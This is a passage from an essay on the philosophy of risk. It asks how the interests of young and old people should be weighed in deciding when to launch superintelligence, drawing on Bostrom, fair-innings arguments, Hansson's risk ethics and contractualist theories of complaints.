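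The case for funding the research holds even if he is wrong about developers. Kuruc and Manley support it for the healthy years it would add, and they point out how little money it gets. In 2022, $390 million of the US National Institutes of Health's $45 billion budget went to the division that studies the basic biology of ageing.

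## Should the interests of the young or of the old get extra weight?

So far, a year of life has counted the same whoever gains or loses it. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. A poor person usually gets more out of $100 than a rich person does, which is one reason to give it to the poor person. Prioritarianism adds a second reason, which Bostrom illustrates by imagining a rich person who has run out of cash, needs a taxi home, and would benefit from the $100 just as much. A prioritarian would still give it to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

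The same two reasons apply to years of life. An extra year may add less to a long life than to a short one, and the earlier calculations with risk aversion already include this effect. Prioritarianism gives the short-lived person further weight.

Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, express the difference in a formula. If w stands for a person's well-being over a whole life, a utilitarian adds up everyone's w. A prioritarian first puts each w through a function g, which rises more and more slowly, and then adds up the results:

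prioritarian value = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + g(w₃) + …

If g is the logarithm and w is the number of years someone lives, a small benefit to a person who lives 40 years counts twice as much as the same benefit to a person who lives 80.

To apply the formula to people of different ages, a prioritarian has to decide whether a 20-year-old or an 80-year-old is worse off and should therefore get extra weight. With a 20% extinction risk that falls by a tenth each year, the 80-year-old would launch at once and the 20-year-old would wait 23 years. Giving the old more weight relative to the young therefore favours an earlier launch.

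### Four answers

Bostrom thinks prioritarianism, on balance, favours an earlier launch than a neutral sum of everyone's interests does. He considers four ways that length of life might make one person better off than another.

One way to assign extra weight is by the number of years a person has left. It seems unfortunate to be close to illness and death, so an 80-year-old with nine years left gets more weight than a 20-year-old with 60. An objection is that anyone who lives long enough, including the 20-year-old, will reach this stage too. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, criticise hospitals on similar grounds for treating the sickest first. A patient whose liver is failing slowly may be healthier today than another patient but worse off in the end.

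Bostrom's second possibility is to count the years a person has already lived. An 80-year-old has had four times as much life as a 20-year-old, so the interests of the young would get extra weight.

Another option is to count total years of life, past and future. Bostrom argues that in rich countries this favours the old, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. He suggests that if recent trends continue, people of about 80 have the shortest total lives. American figures don't support this. At 2024 death rates, a 20-year-old can expect to live to 79.7, a 60-year-old to 83.6 and an 80-year-old to 89.4, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of dying younger. Even if death rates at every age fell by 1% a year, the 20-year-old could expect to live only to about 85. Bostrom leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

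A breakthrough in treating ageing could reverse this result. If rejuvenation became available in 20 years without superintelligence, most of today's 20-year-olds could live for centuries, while almost all of today's 80-year-olds would have died before then. The old would then be much worse off than the young.

Bostrom calls his last possibility the "full cup". On this view, a life is like a cup that fills up at about age 70, so dying before then is bad but living much longer adds little. The young get extra weight because they might never reach 70. An early AI launch could kill them before that age, whereas people over 70 have little to lose. A successful launch would also be worth less, since much of its expected benefit comes from very long lives. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date would be significantly later.

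| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer total life | The young at present American death rates, the old if ageing becomes treatable within decades | Later or earlier |
| Having reached about 70 | The young | Significantly later |

Giving the old extra weight might not change the date much, because there are few of them. In the same model, a five-year delay adds 115 expected years to a 20-year-old's life and takes 199 from an 80-year-old's. But the world has about 23 people under 30 for every person aged 80 or over. If the 20-year-old is typical of the first group and the 80-year-old of the second, a year for an old person would have to count about 13 times as much as a year for a young one to make the delay a mistake. If g is the logarithm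 of remaining years, a year for the old person counts only about six times as much, so the best delay would be shorter but still greater than zero.

Bostrom adds that old people often care about their grandchildren, and that the people they care about are younger than they are on average. Giving the old extra weight therefore also gives the young some indirect weight, though he thinks the effect is slight.

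### Two patients who will die at 30

Bostrom rejects the argument that the young should get extra weight because they have lived fewer years. He bases this on a case of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30. There is one dose of a therapy, and whoever gets it will live to 50. If people were better off for having lived longer, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim. Bostrom finds that implausible and says their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger because the 20-year-old has less time left.

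He is right that past years don't matter by themselves here, since both patients face a life of 30 years and the 10-year-old is just at an earlier point in it. But the case guarantees that both will reach 30. Suppose instead that the disease kills within days, and that the therapy gives either patient another 20 years. The patients would die at 10 and 20 without it, and at 30 and 40 with it. The benefit is the same, but the 10-year-old now has the shorter life with or without the therapy, so counting total years also favours the 10-year-old.

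Extinction is like the second case, because it would end one person's life at 20 and another's at 80. People who feel that the 80-year-old has already had a long life can say that living 20 years in total is much worse than living 80. Bostrom's example doesn't count against this claim, which doesn't require past years to matter by themselves.

### A fair innings

The idea that the old have had their turn comes from debates about health care. In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) begins by arguing against it. He says that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, but everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life. On this view, losing it is the same injustice at 17 or 70, so age should make no difference to whom doctors save.

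Harris also sees something unfair in an old person taking the last hospital bed when someone much younger needs it. The fair innings argument, named after a player's turn at batting in cricket, is an attempt to explain why. On this view, some span of life, such as 70 years, is a fair share. Everyone should have an equal chance of reaching it, and any further years are a bonus that people may have to give up if others need help to reach it.

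The threshold for a fair innings is hard to set. If it is 70, a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old who need the same dialysis machine should have an equal chance, because both are below it. But the 30-year-old can reply that 40 years looks like a fair innings to her. The younger person in any pair can make the same reply, so the threshold falls towards zero.

Harris considers an answer that compares living a life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to finish, then four minutes is no fairer an allowance than three, since neither is enough. Likewise, a 40-year life might be no fairer than a 30-year one if both are too short for what life has to offer. He finds this only partly convincing, because people value the distance they cover as well as finishing. His final version applies only when not everyone can be saved and no reasonable person would doubt that one patient is nearing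 old age and the other isn't. In closer cases, he would choose at random.

The health economist Alan Williams made the idea of a "fair innings" quantitative in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). He describes a feeling that people who die before a normal span have been cheated, while those who live beyond it are on borrowed time. His measure covers the length and quality of a person's whole life and reflects a dislike of inequality. He concludes that fairness requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. If a drug could give ten good years to either a 25-year-old or a 75-year-old, efficiency would favour neither, but the fair innings argument would favour the younger person.

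The full-cup view, unlike the fair innings argument, implies that the years after 70 are worth little even to the person who lives them. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which rejuvenation might remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and survivors who answered again a year later would give up even less. This is good evidence against the full-cup view but not against the fair innings argument, because an 80-year-old's next year can be precious to them and still have a weaker claim than a 20-year-old's.

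The two views also differ if lives become much longer. A cup that is full at 70 now would still be full at 70, but Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500 too. Harris likewise expects the meaning of "old age" to shift as medicine postpones death. An 80-year-old would then be 420 years short of a fair innings and a 20-year-old 480 years short, and on Harris's version both would have an equal claim.

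The 80-year-old has had a fair innings by today's standard, but is far short of one by the standard that a successful launch might create. Today's standard seems the right one for choosing the launch date, because Harris bases the threshold on the number of years available to most people, and before launch nobody can expect to live for centuries. After a successful launch, the longer standard would apply, and having lived 80 years would be a poor reason to give someone the lowest priority for rejuvenation.

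### Planning a whole life

Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, argues that favouring the young need not be discrimination in the way that favouring one race or sex is. A hospital that favours white patients harms the same people throughout their lives, but one that favours patients of 25 over patients of 65 can treat everyone alike over their whole lives, because each person passes through both ages.

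The philosopher Dennis McKerlie calls Daniels's theory the most influential of its kind. It holds that a fair division between age groups is the one a prudent person would choose when planning their whole life. Persad and colleagues use the same idea to explain why many people want doctors to save the young first. A planner with a limited supply of lifesaving treatment would use most of it early, to improve their chance of growing old.

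Priority for the young can be defended as moving benefits from later to earlier in each person's life. This defense works well for a permanent health service, but less well for superintelligence, which is launched only once. Today's 80-year-olds didn't benefit at 20 from a policy of delaying superintelligence for the sake of the young. If society now waits 20 years, they will suffer nearly all the deaths caused by the delay and get almost none of the benefit, so the policy moves benefits from them to younger people.

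One way to adapt the theory is to imagine a planner who doesn't know how old they will be when society chooses the date. Suppose they have an equal chance of being 20, 40, 60 or 80. With the same falling 20% risk, they can expect an average of 1,120 more years if the launch is immediate, 1,140 if it comes in five years and 1,078 if it comes in ten. Of the three, they would choose the five-year delay, which is too late for the 80-year-old and much too early for the 20-year-old. The planner gives neither group extra weight, so prudence alone supports a compromise on the date. Giving priority to the young needs a further argument about fairness.

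Juliana Bidadanure, in *Justice Across Ages* (2021), argues that comparing whole lives isn't enough, because people of different ages should also be able to live together as equals now, even if unequal treatment would balance out over time. Her view counts against any policy that treats the old as people whose lives no longer matter, though it doesn't determine a launch date.

Persad and colleagues combine several principles in what they call the complete lives system. They give priority to people who haven't yet had a complete life, but they also consider how long a patient is likely to live after treatment and how many people doctors can save. When patients are roughly equal, they use a lottery. Under this system, people between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority, and small children and the old get less.

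Persad and colleagues rank small children below adolescents because adolescents have received years of care and education and have plans that only a longer life can fulfil. They think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a two-month-old baby, which is close to McMahan's view of how bad death is for the person who dies. According to *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010), their critics Kerstein and Bognar would also put adolescents before infants, but for a different reason. Kerstein and Bognar would also treat the sickest first, so even specialists disagree about who counts as worst off.

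Persad and colleagues deliberately left the length of a complete life open. Their system requires only that citizens value a complete life, "however defined", and accept that people who fall short of one have stronger claims. They designed it for things like donor hearts, where saving one patient means losing another, whereas a failed AI launch would kill people of every age together. The system could help to decide how much safety the young may demand when it uses up time that old people have left, but it can't rank the victims of an extinction, since nobody could save some of them and not others.

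### How much priority for the young?

Adler and colleagues prove that prioritarianism supports a version of the fair innings argument. They compare the social value of slightly reducing the current risk of death for two people who differ only in age. When the future is uncertain, ex ante prioritarianism applies the function g to each person's expected well-being, while ex post prioritarianism applies g to each way a life might turn out and then takes the average.

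Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism both favour the young more strongly than utilitarianism does. In an example that Adler and colleagues take from the philosopher Greg Bognar, a drug would give ten healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian is indifferent, but both kinds of prioritarian choose the 20-year-old. The ex ante prioritarian does so because the younger patient has the lower expected lifetime total. The ex post prioritarian compares the lives themselves, and gives more weight to extending a life from 20 years to 30 than from 70 to 80.

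The table applies the methods to current American life expectancies. It shows the value of protecting a 20-year-old from a small risk of death as a multiple of the value of protecting an 80-year-old from the same risk. The calculations use average lifespans and treat all years as equally good. Moderate priority uses g(w) = log w, and strong priority uses g(w) = −1/w.

| Method | Moderate priority | Strong priority |
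|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 12 | 28 |

The ex ante method adds little because the two people can expect to live to similar ages, 79.7 and 89.4, while the ex post method adds much more because it compares a death at 20 with a death at 80.

The proof assumes that the two people have the same income at each age and the same chance of surviving each year of life, which rules out medical progress that only the younger one would live to see. That is why Adler and colleagues and Bostrom can reach opposite conclusions about total years. If today's 20-year-olds could expect to live for centuries and today's 80-year-olds couldn't, the ex ante method would give the old more weight. The proof also assumes that fairness concerns whole lives. Someone who cares only about the years people have left can accept the proof and still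 give priority to the old.

A launch would also involve much more than a small change in risk. The next table therefore shows the break-even risk of a launch that gives survivors 1,400 more years, calculated with the ex post method and, again, average lifespans.

| Age | No priority | Moderate priority | Strong priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 68% | 24% |
| 80 | 99% | 96% | 89% |

With strong priority, the 20-year-old's limit falls by three-quarters, because a life that ends at 20 is a very bad outcome and 1,400 extra years count for little more than a few hundred. The 80-year-old's limit barely changes, because their worst outcome is still a long life.

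But the ex post method can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects, as Adler and colleagues explain, and some philosophers reject the method for this reason. With these numbers, a launch with a 50% extinction risk would raise the 20-year-old's expected remaining years from 60 to 700, yet strong priority would still count it as a change for the worse. The ex ante method avoids this problem, but it can rank a gamble above a certain outcome even when it ranks every possible result of the gamble below that outcome.

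### The sick and the poor

Bostrom extends his argument to the sick, the poor and the miserable, who also have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Since prioritarians give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, he argues that they should favour an earlier date too.

This is persuasive for people with incurable illnesses. Giving extra weight to the interests of a 20-year-old with six months to live doesn't depend on any theory about age, because that person is badly off by all four of Bostrom's measures. They have little time left, have lived only 20 years, and will die long before 70.

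The argument from poverty is weaker. Bostrom acknowledges that poor countries have younger populations, but says their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. That isn't true of every pair of countries. The typical Malian is so much younger than the typical Japanese person that the Malian has more years to lose and more time to wait. The case for an early launch then depends on how much better life would become, and it would be weaker still if new treatments reached Mali late.

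A Malian has fewer years to lose than a Japanese person of the same age, so the Malian's break-even risk is higher. If a successful launch gives 1,400 years and later years are discounted at 3%, the break-even risk for a 20-year-old is 21% in Mali and 12% in Japan. A 15% risk would then be worth taking for the 20-year-old in Mali but not for the one in Japan.

But much of that difference comes from problems that people already know how to reduce, such as unsafe water and a lack of clinics. If Malians had Japanese death rates, a 15% risk would be too high for them as well. A government or company that could help improve those conditions can't fairly cite them as a reason to expose Malians to more danger. Similarly, people with no other way to feed their families may be right to accept an employer's offer of dangerous work, but their poverty doesn't make the danger acceptable.

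Harris makes a related point about a man with terminal cancer who is then hurt in an accident. Rescuers leave him to die because he has only six months to live, and Harris calls this a double injustice: "Because I have once been unlucky I'm now no longer worth saving." Persad and colleagues also refuse to let injustice lower a person's claim. They give adolescents priority partly because of the education and care that society has invested in them, but they would give poor adolescents the same priority as rich ones, even if society had invested less in them.

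Prioritarianism itself can support this objection, because it gives extra weight to the losses of the worse off as well as their gains. A 10% extinction risk takes 4.9 expected years from a 20-year-old in Mali, who can expect to live to 68.7, and 6.5 from a 20-year-old in Japan, who can expect to live to 85.4. With moderate ex ante priority, the Malian's loss counts as much as a loss of 6.1 years would for the Japanese person, which is almost equal to the Japanese person's actual loss. With strong priority, it counts as much as 7.5 years and is the larger loss.

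The American simulation by Adler and colleagues shows the same pattern for income. Under utilitarianism, reducing a rich person's risk of death has more value than reducing a poor person's. Giving moderate priority to the worse off almost removes the difference, and giving them strong priority reverses it. The usual economic method, which relies on what people would pay, generally values reducing the risk for someone near the top of the income scale more than 20 times as much as for someone near the bottom.

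How much priority the worse off should get is partly a question about public values. Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, proposed a way to measure those values. People imagine two groups of equal size, with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. They can give everyone two more years, or give four more years to the worse-off group alone. If they choose the second option, the researcher cuts the four years to three, and then to two. At that point the worse-off group gains two years under either option, so someone who still chooses the second would deny the better-off group two years purely to narrow the gap.

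Williams would then describe the groups as women and men instead of professional and unskilled households, to see whether the cause of the gap affects people's answers. A similar experiment could test the argument from poverty by asking people whether they would accept a higher extinction risk for a group with short lives, and whether they would still accept it after learning that better health care could close the gap.

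A poor woman who expects no such help may still want an early launch, and it would be wrong to dismiss her preference just because her situation is unjust. She has to choose between the futures open to her. But a government that could improve her health care and also influence the launch date isn't limited to those futures.

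## Are equal chances of death equal burdens?

When two patients need the same donor kidney and neither has a better claim to it, many people think it fair to toss a coin. One patient will die, so the outcome is unequal, but both had the same chance of getting the kidney. The toss is fair ex ante, that is, judged by people's prospects before the outcome is known. An AI launch with a 10% extinction risk seems fair in the same way, because a child and an 80-year-old have the same chance of dying from it.

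Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, argued that people may prefer to spread risks evenly among individuals, and that common measures such as the expected number of deaths ignore this. If one factory exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1% risk of death and another is certain to kill ten workers, the expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but few people would call them equally fair.

Sarin (1983), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, separates equal chances from equal outcomes. He compares four two-person situations, each of which has an average of one death, and scores equality of outcome from 0 to 1.

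| Situation | Each person's chance of death | Equality of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides whether both die or both live | 50% and 50% | 1 |
| A separate coin toss for each person | 50% and 50% | 0.5 |
| A coin toss decides which one dies | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| One named person dies | 100% and 0% | 0 |

Broome objected that Keeney's original measure rated choosing a victim by coin toss no higher than simply naming one. Sarin responds by scoring chances and outcomes separately, and Keeney and Winkler (1985) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*.

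Extinction is like the coin toss in which both people die or both live. It is perfectly equal before and after the event, but that doesn't make it good. In a worked example, Sarin shows that someone who weights equal outcomes more than a quarter as heavily as avoiding deaths would prefer this toss to one that kills exactly one person. A devoted couple might have that preference about their own lives, but it would be a strange reason to risk everyone's lives.

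Sarin's scores also depend only on who lives and who dies. To measure unequal chances, he adds up how far each person's risk is from the average, which gives zero for a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who both face a 10% risk. The same calculation gives about 5 years when applied to the expected years they lose, which are about 6 and 0.9. Keeney's preference for balanced risks also assumes that other things are equal, including the benefits people receive, which isn't true of a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

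### Five measures

The table shows five ways to compare what a 10% extinction risk does to two Americans of these ages.

| Measure | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of death from the launch | 10% | 10% |
| Expected years lost | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Share of remaining years lost | 10% | 10% |
| Expected total lifespan | Falls from 79.7 to 73.7 | Falls from 89.4 to 88.5 |
| Net change if success gives 1,400 years | +1,200 years | +1,251 years |

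The argument for measuring burdens by the probability of death is that each person has one life and all lives have equal worth. A government that uses this measure doesn't need to ask about anyone's age or health, and it can't quietly decide that endangering some people matters less. But people whose lives have equal worth can still lose different amounts by dying.

Whether the risk raises both people's chance of dying equally depends on the period measured. On launch day, it adds ten percentage points for each of them. Over the next ten years, it raises the 20-year-old's chance of dying from about 1% to 11%, but the 80-year-old's only from 56% to 60%, because most of the 80-year-olds it might kill would have died in that time anyway. Over a whole lifetime without life extension, each person's chance of dying is already 100%, so the risk can change only when they die.

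**Expected years lost** take this into account, so they are the best measure of how much each person loses from the risk alone. One of their two weaknesses is that they treat every year as equally valuable. If each further year adds less value than the one before, as it does under the risk aversion Bostrom uses, the 20-year-old's loss is about four times the 80-year-old's instead of more than six times.

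Expected losses of life are also averages. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains when averages are a safe guide. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance does not even out for a unique event, and Hansson notes that no set of other decisions is large enough to balance something like a nuclear war. The same is true of extinction. An expected loss of six years is still a reasonable way to describe a prospect, but we can't count on actual losses to average out.

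The **share of remaining years lost** is the probability of death in another form. It is the expected years lost divided by the years remaining, or (p × L) ÷ L, which is always p. Equal shares therefore add no information beyond equal chances of death. They may seem like a compromise because a 10% risk resembles a flat tax of 10%, with everyone losing a tenth of their remaining time in expectation. For someone with a week to live, that tenth is about 17 hours.

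The comparison with a tax also fails because someone who pays 10% keeps the other 90%, whereas someone killed by the launch loses all their remaining years. People who think a flat tax is harder on the poor might say that losing years is hardest on an 80-year-old, who has so few left. That is a reason to care about the 80-year-old's loss, but it depends on giving some people's years extra weight, and the equal shares don't support that.

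**Expected total lifespan** includes the years people have already lived. The 20-year-old starts with the lower figure and loses more from the shared risk, so the gap grows from about 10 years to 15. This measure will appeal to anyone who thinks fairness concerns whole lives. But the 80-year-old's figure is higher because they were lucky enough to survive this long. At current death rates, about 40% of people who reach 20 die before 80.

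It is unclear whether fairness should correct for that luck. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* describes a similar puzzle about coin tosses. If equal chances are fair, then once a toss has picked a winner, it might seem fairer to toss again, and so on forever. One reply is that people should look at the chances at the relevant time and let the past count, so one fair toss is enough. On that view, an 80-year-old who had the same prospects at 20 as everyone else has no unfair advantage to correct. Today's 80-year-olds had worse prospects at 20 than today's 20-year-olds have, because death rates have fallen.

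The **net gain or loss** includes what people might get in return for the risk. A person deciding whether to support a launch needs to know both the risk and the possible benefits, but the benefits are much less certain than the loss of life. The next table shows how the net change at a 10% risk varies with the benefits of success.

| What success brings | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra years | −6.0 | −0.9 |
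| 20 extra years | +12 | +17 |
| 1,400 years | +1,200 | +1,251 |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | +1.5 | +21 |

Under a sufficiently optimistic assumption about the benefits, almost any risk looks good for the people exposed to it, and developers have an interest in making that assumption. The net figure is the right one for deciding whether to launch, but only if it uses honest estimates of how likely the benefits are. It is a poor guide to who bears the burden of a failure, because a 20-year-old who dies on launch day receives none of the 1,200 years.

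### A risk that nobody can divide

With most dangers, a government can change who bears the risk. It can move a polluting factory, vaccinate one group first or keep young workers away from radiation. In an extreme example from Hansson, a chemical plant has a gas leak. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person.

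A risk of extinction can't be set higher for some people than for others. For the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old to lose two expected years each, a government would have to give the younger person a risk of about 3% and the older one a risk of 21%. But a launch that kills everyone kills both of them, so their risks on launch day must be the same. An AI disaster that killed only some people could affect age groups differently, as a pandemic does.

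Everyone faces the same risk on launch day because extinction would kill everyone, so nobody can take credit for that equality as a fair arrangement. The fairness of a launch has to depend on things people can change, such as its timing, the size of the risk and the other benefits people receive.

Reducing the total risk of extinction helps everyone but doesn't change the ratio of young people's expected losses to old people's. Launching the AI later raises that ratio, because fewer of today's old people would still be alive at the launch.

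Other benefits could partly compensate people for the risk, but they would have to come before the launch or after a successful one, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. After an accident at a power station, by contrast, the owner can pay the victims' families.

Compensation in advance would have to be very generous. To offset a 10% risk of death, an American 20-year-old would need about 66 remaining years instead of 60, slightly more than a Japanese 20-year-old has now. A Malian 20-year-old would need about 54 years instead of 49. Closing a third of the gap with Japanese life expectancy would be enough for the Malian, but people in Mali have a good claim to better health care whether or not anybody launches superintelligence.

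The most useful benefits for the old would be treatments that help them survive a delay, and early access to rejuvenation after a successful launch. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney discusses projects such as power plants, where a small group bears the risk and a different group benefits. A launch exposes everybody, but a similar unfairness arises if only some of the survivors can get rejuvenation. An 80-year-old without access bears the full risk, while other people get the long lives.

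### When may people impose a risk?

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. He then looks for a rule to determine when they do. Standard risk analysis allows a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. He rejects this because it lets a large enough gain for some people justify any danger to others.

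The opposite rule would forbid exposing anyone to a risk unless that person gains more than they lose from it. This protects everybody, but it would ban driving, since a stranger's car journey endangers pedestrians without benefiting them. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. Pedestrians accept the danger from other people's cars because they may drive too, and people who live near one factory accept its fumes because they use the products of another. Under the resulting rule, a risk must be part of a social system that benefits each person exposed to it.

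He finds even this insufficient, because it would allow a society in which one class lives safely while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside the society. His final version therefore requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The requirement that each person benefit already rules out some launches that would raise the average. In the earlier example, a launch carries a 50% risk of extinction and otherwise adds 20 years to each life. The 80-year-old gains about five expected years, while the 20-year-old loses 20. An old enough population might gain on average, but the launch would still fail Hansson's test because it makes the young worse off.

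At a 10% risk, both people gain, but the gains may not be fair. With 1,400 years of life after success and a 3% discount rate, the 20-year-old gains the equivalent of 1.5 present years and the 80-year-old gains 21. This looks like Hansson's two classes, with one group doing very well and the other barely better off. But both end up with the same prospects, worth about 29 present years, and the 80-year-old gains more because they started with much less. The launch is unfair to the young if fairness requires equal gains or takes into account the years people have already lived, but not if it only requires equally good futures. Hansson's rule doesn't specify which standard to use, and he describes it as a preliminary proposal that needs more detail.

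His argument also depends on reciprocity, which is mostly missing here. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, and millions of people can take part. A launch would let a handful of people endanger everyone else, who could never do the same to them. So even if it improved everyone's prospects, it would be harder than traffic to justify as part of a fair exchange of risks, and people might not have agreed to it either.

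### Whose complaint is stronger?

Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed, gives a more definite way to compare the young with the old. It holds that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject, and it compares individuals' objections, or complaints, one at a time instead of adding them up. The strength of a person's complaint against a policy is how much worse the policy makes that person's prospects than an alternative would. On this view, the right policy is the one whose strongest complaint is weaker than the strongest complaint against any alternative. If doctors can either save one woman's life or spare any number of people a mild headache, they should save her, because no single headache is nearly as bad as her death.

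Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, extended this to uncertain outcomes. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's view with one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die. Someone who compares final outcomes would choose the first vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a disabled one. Frick compares the children's prospects and chooses the second, which is what any parent would want if they cared only about their own child.

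Frick's method, applied to a launch, multiplies the loss by its probability. Suppose the choice is between launching now, at a 20% risk of extinction, and launching in ten years, after the risk has fallen by a tenth each year to 7%. Suppose also that a successful launch immediately brings treatment for ageing.

| Chance of surviving to receive treatment | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 80% |
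| Launch in ten years | 92% | 41% |
| Change from waiting | +12 points | −39 points |

The 20-year-old has a 99% chance of living another ten years and then a 93% chance of surviving the launch. The 80-year-old has only a 44% chance of living that long, and so a 41% chance of also surviving the launch (31% with a constant death rate, as in Bostrom's model). So the older person's complaint against waiting is about three times as strong as the younger person's complaint against launching now, and Frick's test favours launching now.

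The result depends on what success would bring. The next table shows how many expected years each person would gain or lose by waiting.

| What success brings | Age 20 | Age 80 | Policy with the weaker complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | +180 | −543 | Launch now |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | +5 | −10 | Launch now |
| 20 extra years | +11 | −6 | Wait |
| No extra years | +8.5 | +1.7 | Wait |

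Without life extension, the 20-year-old loses about 12 expected years of life by launching now rather than never, and the 80-year-old loses 1.9. Waiting ten years avoids most of that loss, so both would rather wait, and the young person has a much stronger complaint against launching now. If success adds 20 years of life, they disagree about whether to wait, but the young person still has the stronger complaint. The old have the stronger complaint only if medicine can soon add far more than 20 years to their lives. The more an 80-year-old doubts that the treatment would reach them, the weaker their complaint against waiting.

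### Problems with comparing complaints

The test's result can also change when more dates are available. The table uses the earlier estimates for a launch that gives 1,400 years, and measures each person's complaint against the date in the table that would be best for them.

| Launch date | Complaint at 20 (years) | Complaint at 80 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 231 | 0 |
| In 5 years | 116 | 199 |
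| In 10 years | 51 | 543 |
| In 20 years | 0 | 1,062 |

When a 20-year wait is also an option, waiting five years wins, because the strongest complaint against it is 199 years, compared with 231 against launching now. If the only options were launching now and waiting five years, launching now would win, because the 20-year-old would lose only 115 years by it, while the 80-year-old would lose 199 by waiting. The method is supposed to settle a real dispute, so it is awkward that adding a 20-year wait, which nobody chooses, changes which of the other dates is right.

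The problem is more serious when we include people who are about to die. Someone who will die tonight without treatment loses their whole chance of a long life if the launch comes tomorrow. At a 20% risk, that chance is worth 1,120 expected years, far more than any 20-year-old loses by launching now. At an extinction risk of p, the dying person's complaint against waiting is (1 − p) × 1,400 years, whereas a young person can gain at most about p × 1,400 years by waiting, even if waiting removes the risk completely. Since somebody is always close to death, the test favours an immediate launch at any extinction risk below about 50%, provided that treatment could save them.

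This gives a tiny number of people control over everyone's safety. If the launch happened now at a 20% risk, an average of 6.6 billion of the people now alive would survive to receive treatment. If about 620 million died during a ten-year wait and the risk fell to 7%, the average would be 7.1 billion. The test favors launching now, despite about 500 million fewer survivors on average, because it doesn't count how many people have each complaint.

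Frick faces a similar problem in a case about miners, as Rüger reports. A miner called Jones is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones because none of the others has as strong a claim, even though reducing their risk would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners it would save 20, and Frick accepts that rescuing Jones would then go too far. He would also count the total loss of life. Rüger objects that this repair is ad hoc and leaves contractualism with little role. But for a launch that affects eight billion people, an untidy theory would be much easier to accept than one in which numbers never matter.

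Rüger also thinks that comparing prospects can make us overlook a victim. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or slightly disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see that the victim would be a woman called Zeta, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the victim. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain kills the victim and 9.52 if the villain disfigures the others. Frick's method then favours letting the victim die, even though the only difference between the two cases is that nobody can see who the victim is.

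A launch would kill everyone or no one, so it has no hidden victims of this kind, whereas a delay has many. Some people will certainly die during ten years of waiting, including about one in a hundred 20-year-olds, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of 1,400 years of life if the launch had come first. If we compare outcomes for the people who die waiting, a 20-year-old has as strong a complaint as an 80-year-old. The age groups then differ mainly in how many of their members die waiting, which is the kind of fact contractualists usually set aside.

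Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's actual outcomes or their prospects. James (2012) describes the dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Looking at actual outcomes makes most public policies difficult to justify, because almost all of them harm somebody, while looking only at prospects makes contractualism hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jussi Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reject the principle that a policy is right whenever it gives everyone better prospects, because such a policy may leave those who end up worst off much worse off. They illustrate this with a decision about breast cancer screening.

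Their objection is less decisive for extinction. Someone who knew how a screening policy would turn out would still have to choose between helping the unlucky few and helping everybody else. An AI launch would kill either everyone or no one, so someone who knew its outcome would face no such choice on launch day. The interests of people who die waiting would still conflict with those of people who live to see the launch.

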